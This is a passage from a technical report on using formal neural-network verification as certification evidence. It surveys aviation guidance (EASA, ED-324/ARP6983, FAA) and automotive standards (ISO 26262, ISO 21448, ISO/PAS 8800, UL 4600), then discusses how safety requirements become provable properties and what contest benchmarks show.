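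AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the consultation was due to last three months. It ended in March 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and in September EASA had still not published its responses to the comments. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that EASA planned a second NPA for 2026 to put the framework into use.

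On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, the most autonomous kind. The comment period closed in August. Issue 2 is the last issue EASA finalised, and both Proposed Issue 03 and the NPA could still change, so applicants who cite EASA's objectives in late 2026 should name the issue they used.

### The ForMuLA study

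In April 2023, EASA had already published a joint study of formal methods with Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft systems. The study, called ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), covers machine learning in general and especially neural networks, according to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*. EASA says the study addressed two objectives, the stability of the learning algorithm and the stability of the trained model.

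Collins Aerospace (2023) wanted EASA to validate formal methods as an anticipated means of compliance for key objectives. It also wanted to position itself as a technology leader, so it had a commercial interest in a favourable result.

The demonstration used a network that estimates the *remaining useful life* of an aircraft component, which is how long the component can stay in service before it needs repair or replacement. An estimate that is too low costs the airline money, and one that is too high could leave a worn part in the aircraft.

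The study considered three kinds of property. Here is what each could mean for an invented network that reads vibration measurements from a bearing and predicts its remaining hours:

- *Robustness*: if every measurement changes by at most 5%, the prediction changes by at most 10 hours.
- *Monotonicity*: if vibration increases and nothing else changes, the predicted life does not increase.
- *If-then*: if every vibration measurement is above a danger limit, the predicted life is below 50 hours.

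All three properties fit the pattern from the first section, with a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y. For monotonicity around one recorded measurement x₀, X contains the inputs with at least as much vibration as x₀, and Y contains every prediction no higher than f(x₀). The engineer gets f(x₀) by running the network once.

The if-then property is the most useful for certification because it reads like an ordinary requirement. An engineer who knows bearings can explain why it should hold, and a reviewer can trace it to the maintenance function. This restores part of the missing traceability from requirement to design, although only as far as the network's overall behaviour and not to any particular weight.

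A verifier can prove all three properties for a useless network. Suppose a broken network predicts 20 hours whatever the input. Its prediction never changes, so it is robust, and never increases, so it is monotonic. The if-then property also holds, because 20 is less than 50. Properties like these can rule out certain kinds of bad behaviour, but to show that the predictions are accurate, the applicant has to compare them with data from real bearings that wore out.

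The learning-algorithm objective, LM-11, is harder to meet with a verifier. It concerns what happens when a developer retrains the network with slightly different data or another random starting point, and a proof about one set of weights doesn't cover the networks that retraining would produce. The developer could train 20 networks and count how many satisfy each property. This would be informative, but a sample of training runs can't prove that a property holds for all of them.

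The study seems to have had a modest effect on EASA's guidance. Issue 2, published eleven months later, doesn't mention formal methods in its advice on the two objectives that ForMuLA addressed. EASA did include the anticipated means of compliance that Collins wanted, but under a neighbouring objective, LM-13, where it still judged formal methods to be "limited to local evaluations".

*Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024), a presentation for the Toulouse AI institute ANITI, applies similar properties to *surrogate* networks, which imitate a slower and more accurate model. These networks are good candidates for formal methods because the slower model can supply the right answer for any input the developer chooses.

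Ducoffe's formula for local stability shows how a verifier can treat several outputs at once. Around a chosen input X, each output i of the network f has a lower limit l_i and an upper limit u_i. For any nearby input Z, the violation is

g(Z; X) = max over i of max( f_i(Z) − u_i(X), l_i(X) − f_i(Z) )

If the limits for an output are 90 and 110 and the network gives 104, the two differences are −6 and −14, so g is −6 and the output is acceptable. If the network gives 113, g is 3 and the property fails. The verifier must show that g is zero or less throughout the neighbourhood. Ducoffe's example neighbourhood extends 5% around X, so this too is a local evaluation.

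### MLEAP

EASA hoped that a research project called MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) would fill several gaps in its guidance, including those on LM-13 and IMP-10. EASA managed the two-year project for the European Commission, and Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and Numalis carried it out. Numalis specialises in formal methods for AI and, according to EASA's slides on the project, edits the ISO/IEC robustness standard.

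The MLEAP project looked for practical methods in three areas: generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and robustness. EASA's Issue 2 appeared before the project's final report and drew on an interim one, mostly for data. One method it takes from MLEAP uses entropy, a measure of how varied or complex the samples are, to find regions of a data set so complex that the developer probably has too few examples of them. This isn't a formal method, but it matters to anyone who uses one, because a developer who proves properties around test points needs some reason to think those points are in the right places.

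The robustness work did not lead EASA to require proofs. EASA's September 2026 paper describes the project as covering practical methods and tools for assurance, and the paper's list of assurance evidence includes "robustness testing" but not formal proof.

### ED-324 and ARP6983

Alongside EASA's rules, a joint committee of EUROCAE's working group WG-114 and SAE International's committee G-34 is writing an industry standard for aircraft and air traffic management. The standard has two designations, ED-324 at EUROCAE and ARP6983 at SAE.

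SAE International and EUROCAE presented Draft 7 of their standard to a meeting at the FAA in August 2025. The first issue covers only supervised learning in which training ends before the network enters service. For airborne systems, it covers nothing above level C, like EASA's guidance. For air traffic management, the draft includes software at assurance level 2, but EASA's Issue 2 excludes it. A supplier of air traffic software could therefore follow the standard and still have an application that EASA won't consider.

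The presentation doesn't mention formal methods. It describes a process whose objectives become stricter as the possible harm increases, and it keeps existing software standards for the code around the network. One of those standards is DO-333, the formal methods supplement, so proofs about that code have an established route to approval. Ducoffe links robustness verification to ARP6983, which suggests that some engineers expect proofs about the network itself to count toward approval too.

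The committee treats safety in machine learning as "performance at thresholds and error acceptance", so a network can give some wrong answers and still pass if its error rate is low enough. In the same presentation, a deployed network is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. These ideas are compatible if "correct" means that the network meets its threshold. But then an applicant whose verifier finds a counterexample has to decide whether it is one of the errors the threshold allows or a defect that needs fixing. An applicant who only ran tests might never have found it. The standard would need rules for treating counterexamples to avoid penalising the more thorough applicant.

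The publication of ED-324 has been delayed. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited comments from August to mid-September, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. That month, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 among the standards under development. The work list on EUROCAE's *WG-114* page seems to give December 2026 as the date for the standard, and it gives June 2027 for the supporting information. An applicant in October 2026 can use the draft for planning but can't yet claim conformity with a published standard.

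### The FAA

The FAA has been involved in all this. Halldale lists it among the members of the group that helped EASA to develop NPA 2025-07.

The FAA-funded *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (2023) explores a different approach, *overarching properties*, which replaces a long list of prescribed activities with a few broad claims that the applicant has to justify. Roughly, these are that the developers have defined the right behaviour, that the system implements it correctly, and that anything extra the system does is harmless. A verifier's proof would fit under the second claim, and would help with the third if the proven property excluded some harmful behaviour.

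The report is research, and its opening notice describes it as an exchange of information, so applicants can't treat it as FAA policy. NASA (2024), also a research document, includes formal methods among the kinds of evidence that could support learned components in aircraft. Neither document can require applicants to use formal methods.

### Beyond the sampled points

Proving local robustness around thousands of test points gives an applicant good evidence about those neighbourhoods, but EASA's stability objective, LM-12, applies to the whole operational design domain (ODD). Under LM-16, the applicant should confirm that the verification covered the whole ODD.

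For a network with few inputs, proofs might cover the whole input domain. If each proof covers a tenth of the range of every input, 100 proofs can cover the domain of a network with two inputs. With six inputs, full coverage takes a million proofs, and 10,000 cover at most 1% of the domain. With 20 inputs, it takes 10^20. The applicant can try larger regions, but this loosens the verifier's bounds and leaves more cases undecided.

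Cameras create another problem because the ODD doesn't describe the network's inputs directly. EASA's use cases include a system that guides landings by camera. Its ODD might include fog, the angle of the sun and the state of the runway, while the network receives only pixels. Fog changes thousands of pixels at once and by large amounts, so a proof for changes of two brightness steps doesn't cover fog, even if it covers all the sensor noise. To prove something about fog, the applicant would first need a mathematical description of how fog changes an image and evidence that the description matches real fog.

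EASA's anticipated means of compliance with LM-12 are test cases, which can't prove that a property holds for every possible image, so it would be unfair to read LM-12 as requiring such a proof. "Covering the whole ODD" therefore has to mean that the applicant chose cases from every part of the ODD and has a good argument that nothing important lies between them.

EASA is less demanding about performance than about stability. For performance, LM-16 refers to covering all *pairs* of ODD parameters. If an ODD has ten parameters and the applicant divides each into five bands, there are nearly 10 million (5^10) combinations of all ten, but only 1,125 pairs of bands from different parameters. Each test covers 45 of these pairs, so 25 tests would be enough if no pair repeated. Some repeats are unavoidable, but a few dozen tests are still enough. However, a failure may occur only when three conditions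 coincide, such as fog, low sun and a wet runway, and the applicant could cover every pair without testing that combination.

In either scheme, local proofs can replace individual test runs and make each case stronger. They don't help the applicant choose the cases or show that the label or prediction at the centre of each neighbourhood was right. Both tasks require data and people who know the operation. If none of the 10,000 photographs shows a wet runway at dusk, EASA can reject the applicant's claim to have covered the ODD, even if the verifier proved every property it was given.

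## What automotive standards ask

Most of the guidance on neural networks in aircraft comes from the authorities that approve the aircraft. Automotive engineers work mainly from four voluntary documents, three from ISO and one from UL, an American safety organization.

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, applies when a malfunction causes a hazard, such as a memory fault that garbles the camera image so that the car drives past a stop sign. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", applies if the car misses the sign even though every part worked as designed, for example because low sun hid the sign from the camera. Critical Systems Labs says that ISO 26262 addresses whether engineers implemented the specified function correctly, while ISO 21448 addresses whether that function is safe enough. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to components that use AI,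 such as a network that detects signs. UL 4600 covers the safety case for an autonomous product as a whole.

| Document | Subject | Edition and status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Harm from malfunctions | Second edition, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Harm without a malfunction | 2022 edition, which replaced a 2019 specification |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | First edition, December 2024; revision planned |
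| UL 4600 | The safety case for autonomous products | Third edition, March 2023 |

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), the part of ISO 26262 on software, remains current after a review in 2024. The newest document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a *publicly available specification* (PAS), which can contain requirements but needs less agreement than a full standard. According to the Serbian standards catalogue, ISO moved it to stage 90.92 in February 2026, meaning that ISO intends to revise it. The Albanian catalogue still lists it at stage 60.60, "published", probably because the entry is out of date.

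A single camera system can fall under several of these documents. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), image pre-processing that doesn't use AI comes under ISO 26262 even when it is part of an AI system, while the AI model comes under ISO/PAS 8800. ISO 21448 covers only functions that depend on awareness of the car's surroundings. For example, ISO says that an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance comes under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448.

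### Known and unknown hazards

Under ISO 21448, engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. Much of this work concerns *triggering conditions*, circumstances that expose a weakness in the system. UL gives the example of an animal on the road that a machine-learning model misclassifies or doesn't detect.

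A verifier can help with a triggering condition that someone has already described. If engineers can define a range of glare mathematically, for example, a verifier may find a failure at a strength that nobody tested. It can't identify conditions that the engineers haven't thought of, such as kangaroos on the road.

*Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019) matches methods from the 2019 specification with academic research. It pairs analysis of triggering events with work on robustness, and analysis of boundary values with work on proving safety properties. These pairings show where verifiers might be useful, but they aren't evidence that ISO recommends verifiers.

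### Formal verification in ISO 26262 Part 6

Engineers give each safety requirement an *Automotive Safety Integrity Level* (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent it.

Part 6 contains tables of software methods with a grade for each ASIL. "++" means highly recommended, "+" means recommended, and "o" means no recommendation for or against. These are some of the grades for verifying a software unit:

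| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Static code analysis | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Requirements-based test | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Semi-formal verification | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Formal verification | o | o | + | + |

Formal verification never gets the top grade, even for ASIL D software, whose failure could easily kill someone. The developer has to choose and justify a suitable combination of methods, and should prefer those with higher grades. A developer can therefore conform without using formal verification.

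These grades are for conventional software, where proof is an established technique. For example, NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* maps Part 6, clause by clause, to a development process based on SPARK, a programming language designed for proof.

### Do the grades carry over to a perception network?

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) examines the 83 software methods in the previous edition of Part 6 and identifies two obstacles to using them on machine learning. First, perception tasks have no complete specification, since nobody can write rules that pick out every pedestrian. Second, people can't interpret a network's weights, which is also the problem in aviation.

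To estimate the damage, Salay and Czarnecki gave a method two points if Part 6 highly recommends it and one if Part 6 recommends it. They then calculated the share of points that belongs to methods that would still work:

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Here R(m, a) is the number of points for method m at ASIL a, and C(m) is 1 if the method still works and 0 if it doesn't. Averaged over the four ASILs, the results were:

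| Situation | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people can't interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian detector has both problems, so any method that works for it has to handle both. By this measure, at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remain.

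Salay and Czarnecki argue that engineers need to understand an implementation to make sense of a formal result. This is less of an obstacle with neural network verifiers, because an engineer can confirm a counterexample without understanding the network's weights. The missing specification is a much harder problem, because a verifier can't prove that a network detects every pedestrian until someone defines "pedestrian" in terms of pixels.

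Formal verification may deserve a higher grade for networks than for ordinary code. O'Brien (2025), in *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, lists techniques that don't directly apply to typical AI models, including code coverage analysis, static code analysis and unit testing. A developer who can't use any of these should arguably rely more on the methods that remain.

But the same grade would then stand for much weaker evidence. A proof about conventional code can show that a function meets its whole specification, whereas a proof about a pedestrian detector usually shows only that its answer is stable around some labelled images. An assessor who saw "formal verification: +" ticked could easily mistake one for the other. A committee would do better to grade particular properties. It could, for instance, highly recommend proofs of stability under sensor noise at ASIL D and make no recommendation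 about proofs of correct detection, which nobody can yet supply. The ASIL would still determine how much rigour the developer needs.

### Verifying an AI component under ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 says in its introduction that AI has too many applications, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on the process or the product. The developer instead has to build an assurance argument for each project.

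Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, lists the requirements for each stage and applies them to a stop-sign detector. For verification, the main ones are:

- The developer *shall* verify the AI system to provide evidence that it meets its safety requirements, and to give confidence that it has no unintended functions or properties.
- The developer *shall* test both the individual components, where possible, and the integrated system.
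- Each test case for a component *shall* have pass/fail criteria, and the test cases *shall* adequately verify the component's requirements within the specified input space.

No requirement in Hawkins's list mentions formal methods. A developer can offer a proof as evidence under the general duty to verify, but the duty to test means a proof can't replace testing altogether.

In the table of contents, Clause 12, on verification and validation, has headings such as "AI component testing" and "Virtual testing vs physical testing", and no heading in it or in the eight annexes names formal methods. According to a note to the clause, which O'Brien quotes, the analysis of requirements for machine learning "relies on statistical tests". Section C.3 of ISO's August 2024 draft covers tailoring the software part of ISO 26262 to machine learning, but all the annexes are informative, so they cannot make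 formal verification compulsory.

Validas' *ISO/PAS 8800* says the specification lacks the AI-specific verification methods and metrics of VDE-AR 2842-61, a German application rule. Validas sells tool qualification services, including for the tool confidence rules in Part 8 of ISO 26262, so it benefits if customers think they need help. But O'Brien, who works for a certification company, also calls ISO/PAS 8800 open-ended. She says this leaves room for new techniques, but that people haven't yet agreed how to show that a developer has reduced AI risk to an acceptable level.

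ISO/PAS 8800 is stricter than ISO/IEC 24029-2 about reporting unmet safety requirements. According to Hawkins, the developer must identify and report cases in which the AI system doesn't fully meet its safety requirements, or meets them only in part of the input space. The report goes to the engineers responsible for the larger system, who might add a second sensor or keep the car off the road in thick fog. So if a verifier finds a counterexample that violates a safety requirement, the developer must report it. Leaving out an undecided case would also be hard to justify if the developer relies on proofs for the surrounding inputs.

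Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers should already have divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets they can verify for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves under certain conditions but can ask the driver to take over. A verifier can't supply the missing targets, and a developer who makes up a target that is easy to prove hasn't shown much about the vehicle's risk.

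### UL 4600's prompts

UL 4600 covers products that operate without human supervision. The table lists the 2023 edition, so anyone citing the standard in a contract should check for a later one.

The core of UL 4600 is a long list of *prompts*, which are topics for the safety case to address. They have four grades, which work roughly as follows:

- *Mandatory*: the safety case has to address the topic.
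- *Required*: the safety case has to address the topic unless it is incompatible with the product. A developer who uses no machine learning can skip the topics on training data.
- *Highly recommended*: the topic is good practice, and a developer who leaves it out should give a reason.
- *Recommended*: the topic is an optional suggestion.

UL 4600 grades topics, using terms similar to those that ISO 26262 Part 6 uses to grade methods. A developer may therefore have to address a topic but be free to choose the method.

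UL 4600 requires the developer to argue in a safety case that the network is acceptably robust to variation in its data, that the training and test data are suitable, and that changes after deployment won't make it unsafe. The developer also has to argue that its verification methods together give acceptable coverage of possible faults and of the conditions in which the product will operate. UL 4600 sets no number for "acceptable", so the developer has to propose criteria and defend them to an independent assessor.

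Local robustness proofs fit the topic of robustness well but, as in aviation, they are much weaker evidence that the developer has covered the operating conditions.

*Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) raises a problem with UL 4600 and the three ISO documents. All four assume that engineers can list the ways a component might fail, but this is hardest for the networks that drive best, which convert camera pixels directly into a driving command.

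### A stop-sign detector

Hawkins's detector receives video frames and returns a box and a label for each sign it finds. It has three safety requirements, slightly simplified here:

1. It correctly detects stop signs on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
2. Where there is no stop sign, it avoids a false detection with a probability above 99% per frame.
3. It places signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

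Hawkins bases the 95% figure on how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable. This works only if the errors are spread out. Suppose a car passes 20 signs and records 50 frames of each. A detector that finds 19 of the signs in every frame and never finds the twentieth meets the 95% requirement, but the car still runs a stop sign. The developer therefore needs data from real drives to check how errors cluster.

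Hawkins combines the three requirements into one score, *mean average precision*, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the detector misses a sign, reports one that isn't there or puts one in the wrong place. The detector must score at least 0.90 across listed ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. These ranges make 1,728 combinations (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3). The original data set has about 52,000 images in 43 classes, or roughly 1,200 per class, so there aren't enough stop signs for even one image per combination. Some combinations may be impossible, and Hawkins fills gaps with synthetic images, but most combinations would still have very few real examples.

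The table lists what a developer might have to show under each document and whether a neural network verifier could help even in principle.

| Document | What the developer would show | Could a verifier address it? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | The pre-processing and the code that runs the network meet their requirements | No, but proof tools for conventional code could |
| ISO 26262 | The system detects or tolerates hardware faults | No |
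| ISO 21448 | Engineers have looked for conditions that could hide a sign | No |
| ISO 21448 | The detector copes with each known condition | Partly, if someone can describe the condition mathematically |
| ISO 21448 | The risk from unknown conditions is acceptably low | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The detector finds signs in 95% of frames | No, because this depends on which frames the car meets |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The position error stays within 1.2 metres | Partly, around images with known positions |
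| ISO/PAS 8800 | Performance holds across the ranges of weather, light and damage | Partly, around labelled images and for modelled conditions |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The data represent UK roads and the car's camera | No |
| UL 4600 | Small changes in the image don't make the detector fail | Yes, around labelled images |
| UL 4600 | Verification covered enough of the operating conditions | Partly, by covering the gaps between test cases |
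| UL 4600 | The manufacturer will notice if performance falls in service | No |

The table for a pedestrian detector would be much the same, but the "partly" entries would be harder to achieve. Regulations fix the shape and colours of a stop sign, whereas a pedestrian's outline changes when they bend, carry an umbrella or push a pram.

### Proving something about fog

Hawkins reports formal evidence only for fog. The aim is to show that the detector spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. Hawkins used DeepCert, a method that provides both test results and formal proofs, and found that the chosen model's score stays at 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

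An assessor would have several questions about this result. Hawkins doesn't separate what DeepCert proved from what it tested. The DeepCert paper is about image classifiers, which only label an image, but this detector must also locate the sign. Neither 0.90 nor 0.5 can be compared with human drivers' performance unless someone has measured how well people see signs in the same fog.

Artificial haze can look like fog to a person, or match it closely by a statistical measure, and still affect a network differently. Ghalan and colleagues ran into this problem with small networks that steer a simulated car. They tried a standard fog formula, whose images matched the simulator's own fog fairly well (an R² of 0.848 on the road area), but abandoned it because the networks reacted far more strongly to the formula than to the simulator's fog.

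Instead they took two simulated frames from the same camera position, one clear and one foggy, and blended them:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_fog − x_clear), for s from 0 to 1

This leaves the verifier with one unknown number, s, instead of thousands of independent pixels, and it can bound how far the steering drifts for every blend at once. On one simulated road, a calculation of this kind covered 133 camera positions in minutes. Checking only clear weather and full fog wasn't enough, because it cleared a network whose worst steering error came at an intermediate strength.

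All the evidence comes from a simulator, and an equal blend of two images may not look like half as much fog. The method couldn't handle rain, because the simulator draws it with a random element that two fixed images can't represent.

Steering also has an advantage over sign detection, because the acceptable output follows from the geometry of the road. The simulated car has 0.668 metres to spare on each side of its lane. At speed v and with wheelbase L, a steering error Δδ that lasts for T seconds moves the car sideways by approximately

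y = v² T² Δδ / (2L)

Setting y to 0.668 metres gives the largest steering error the car can tolerate. At 20 miles per hour, this is about 0.84 degrees if the error lasts roughly 1.85 seconds, as the highway data imply. A verifier can check this limit for any image if it has the steering command for the clear view as a reference. There is no such formula for the right answer from a stop-sign detector, so proofs about it still depend on correctly labelled images.

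## Turning a safety requirement into a provable property

None of the standards or guidance described so far supplies a property that a verifier can check, so the developer has to write one. A verifier accepts only limits on the network's inputs and a condition on its outputs. A requirement can lose much of its meaning when the developer translates it into that form, and the verifier can't detect the loss because it never receives the original requirement.

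### From a sentence to a box

Take an invented requirement for the CIFAR-10 classifier: "The system shall recognise cars in daylight despite camera noise." A developer might translate it in three steps:

1. Nobody can write a formula for "a car in daylight", so the developer collects photographs of cars in daylight. The property now covers small regions around those photographs, not every car.
2. The developer replaces "camera noise" with a maximum change ε to each pixel value. This leaves out blur, dirt on the lens and any noise larger than ε. It also takes in patterns that no sensor would produce, which makes the property harder to prove.
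3. "Recognise" becomes "the score for 'car' is higher than every other score".

The third step loses little of the safety requirement for a classifier but can lose more for a detector. In the object-detection problems that Ladner and colleagues describe, the property holds if at least one predicted box contains the right object with enough confidence. A network could satisfy this property and still report cars that aren't there.

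For a photograph x₀ with the correct label c, the result is local robustness in the *maximum norm*, the usual measure of distance from the first section:

max over i of |x_i − x₀,i| ≤ ε ⇒ f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every label j ≠ c

Here x_i is the i-th pixel value and f_j(x) is the network's score for label j. The permitted images form a box with one dimension for each pixel value. If ε is two steps, a value of 254 may become anything from 252 to 255, because 255 is the maximum.

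The developer then has to write the negation of the property, because the verifier's input file describes a counterexample. For the classifier, a counterexample is an image in the box for which one or more of the nine other labels match or beat "car". The verifier proves the property by showing that no such image exists. An easy mistake is to join the nine conditions with "and" instead of "or". The verifier then searches for an image on which all nine labels match or beat "car", so a proof shows only that "car" always beats at least one other label.

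### How much do 10,000 boxes cover?

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every CIFAR photograph is a point in a cube with 3,072 dimensions. A box with a radius of 1/255 has sides of length 2/255, so it fills this fraction of the cube:

(2/255)^3072 ≈ 10^−6468

Ten thousand such boxes fill at most about 10^−6464.

But volume is a poor measure of coverage. A box that excludes only the brightest 0.1% of each value's range would contain every photograph that has no value at full brightness, yet it would fill only 0.999^3072 of the cube, or less than 5%. Nearly everything in the cube is static, as with the possible images counted under ISO/IEC 24029-2. Natural images occupy a thin subset because neighbouring pixels tend to resemble each other and objects have regular shapes.

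The figure of 10^−6464 therefore doesn't show that the proofs miss almost all the photographs that matter, but the effects of ordinary changes in lighting and camera angle suggest that they do. If a cloud moves and every value rises by three steps, the new photograph is outside the box around the old one, although a person would barely notice the change. If the camera turns far enough to shift the picture by one pixel, values along the edges of objects can change by dozens of steps. The 10,000 boxes may contain hardly any other photographs that a camera would take.

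To get from the proven points to the whole domain, the developer needs another premise, which is that every image the system will meet lies in one of the boxes. If M is the set of those images and B(x) is the box around photograph x, the premise is

M ⊆ B(x₁) ∪ B(x₂) ∪ … ∪ B(x₁₀₀₀₀)

No verifier can check this, because nobody has a formula for M. A developer can test it by taking new photographs with the same camera and measuring how far each is from the nearest proven one. For varied road scenes, the share of new photographs within 1/255 of a proven one is likely to be close to zero, since photographs of two different cars differ by much more than that in at least one pixel. The developer could instead treat the proven photographs as a random sample and estimate how often the property holds elsewhere, but this would not prove that it holds throughout the domain.

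### Proofs over whole regions

When a network has few inputs, a developer can define a safety property without sample points. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, which describe the relative position of two aircraft and how they are moving. One of the ten properties requires, roughly, that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards this one. Each of these conditions becomes a limit on an input, such as a narrow range of angles for "straight ahead". A proof then covers every combination of values within those limits, without any labelled examples. MathWorks publishes a worked example with a table of all ten properties and their input constraints.

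The contest checks four of the properties on all 45 networks in the family and each of the other six on a single network, for a total of 186 problems. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved the property in 139 problems and refuted it in 47.

Even so, the ten properties cover only some of the possible encounters. More computing power alone wouldn't fix this, because someone would first have to specify acceptable advice for the other encounters, including those where experts might disagree about whether to turn left or right.

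The simple control systems from the first section, a set of problems called cersyve, avoid this difficulty. Their developers can cover an entire bounded state space of two to six dimensions because they check whether the network correctly marks out a region where the system can stay safe forever, rather than whether it gives the right answer in each state.

Consider a car that approaches a wall and can brake at 5 m/s². At distance d and speed v, define

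V = v²/(2 × 5) − d

V is the stopping distance minus the distance to the wall. At 10 m/s and 8 metres from the wall, V is 2, so the car will crash. At 12 metres, V is −2 and the car can stop. After one second of full braking from there, the car is 4.5 metres from the wall and moving at 5 m/s, and V is still −2.

Let h(x) ≤ 0 mean that state x is safe at this moment, and let x⁺ be the state one step later under the chosen controller. A verifier has to prove two statements for every state x:

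- If V(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0.
- If V(x) ≤ 0, then V(x⁺) ≤ 0.

The first condition ensures that the region where V ≤ 0 contains no unsafe states, and the second ensures that the system never leaves it. A system that starts in the region therefore stays safe at every later step, even though the verifier checked only one step.

For more complicated systems, nobody has a simple formula for V. In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) train a network to act as V instead. When the verifier finds a counterexample, they train the network on it and try again until the proof succeeds. They report verified networks for all nine of their tasks.

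The time a verifier needs typically grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions, and Yang and colleagues found that verifying a fairly small network for a four-dimensional system could take more than two hours. Training on counterexamples also tends to shrink the region, and in some of their experiments it disappeared. An assessor should watch for this, because an empty region satisfies both statements. If V is positive everywhere, no state has V ≤ 0, and the proof is valid but useless. So the developer has to report the region's size as well as whether the proof succeeded.

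The contest included 12 cersyve networks, and the best verifiers proved the properties for six and refuted them for the other six. The benchmark has a pre-trained and a fine-tuned network for each task, so the even split may mean that fine-tuning repaired the failures. However, the published totals don't show which networks passed.

Like the reachability properties in ISO/IEC 24029-2, all these proofs depend on an accurate model of how the system moves. In a related set of contest problems about a small quadrotor aircraft, that model is a neural network trained to imitate the real equations. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) shows how a developer can account for a different source of error, the approximation in the learned function V. A verifier proves that V satisfies its defining equation to within set tolerances over the whole domain of interest. From those tolerances,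 the developer can calculate one region guaranteed to contain the true region and another guaranteed to lie inside it, then choose whichever errs on the safe side.

### Describing the scene instead of the pixels

A camera image has thousands of values, but only a few things about the scene may matter, such as the aircraft's position on a taxiway. Several contest problems use this to cover larger or more realistic changes. The table shows the best verifier's results for each set, taken from Ladner and colleagues.

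| Problem set | What the inputs describe | Inputs | Proven | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | An aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway, plus two numbers for the surroundings | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| cGAN | The distance to a vehicle ahead, plus four numbers for the surroundings | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Distribution shift | A fixed image of a digit and a description of how to shear it | 792 | 64 | 8 | 0 |
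| safeNLP | The position of a sentence in a space of meanings | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| MetaRoom | Pixel values, within limits calculated from a camera's movement | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |

The first three sets use a *generative model*, a network that produces an image from a short list of numbers. The developer connects its output to the input of the network under test and runs the verifier on the combined network. For the taxiway controller, the verifier checks that the controller's command stays close to that of a much simpler linear model for every image the generative model can produce over a range of positions and headings. Those images can differ by far more than two brightness steps.

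This approach replaces the missing premise about photographs with the premise that the generative model can produce every image the camera will see. A model trained only on dry taxiways may never produce a wet one, and then the proof doesn't cover wet taxiways. A developer could test the premise by taking real photographs and searching for the model's input numbers that reproduce each one most closely. If the closest match is always within a few brightness steps, the developer could try to prove the property for every generated image and any change to it of that size. But the verifier would then have to handle thousands of pixel inputs again.

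The cGAN problems also require the assumption that a learned network estimates distance correctly. The property to prove is that a generated picture shows a vehicle at the requested distance, but a second learned network estimates that distance. A proof therefore shows that the two networks agree, though both could be wrong.

The inputs in safeNLP are sentences, such as a user's question about whether a chatbot is human. For each sentence, the benchmark converts generated rephrasings to points in a 30-dimensional space and uses the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier checks whether the classifier gives every point in the box the right label. The box may still miss some real users' wordings or include sentences that mean something else.

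MetaRoom concerns indoor robots whose cameras move slightly. It uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room to calculate how each pixel changes as the camera moves along one axis or rotates about another. It then records the lowest and highest value of each pixel and gives the verifier the resulting box. This loses information because the box allows each edge pixel to change independently, whereas all the edges in a real picture move left together when the camera moves right. Most images in the box correspond to no camera position, so a counterexample may be an image the robot could never see.

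The box also grows quickly, because a movement that shifts an edge across a pixel can turn that pixel from dark to bright. That may be why the movements are so small, as little as 10 micrometres of travel or 0.00025 degrees of rotation in each direction.

If there is only one dimension to cover, 50,000 proofs of 20 micrometres each would cover a metre of travel. At the contest's limit of 5.8 hours per 100 problems, they would take about four months on one machine. If 6% of the properties were false, as in the contest, the developer would also have to explain 3,000 gaps. If the camera can rotate by up to a degree as it moves, full coverage would take about 100 million proofs. Even then, the proofs would apply only to the scanned room, with the furniture and lighting as they were during the scan.

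### Comparing two inputs or two networks

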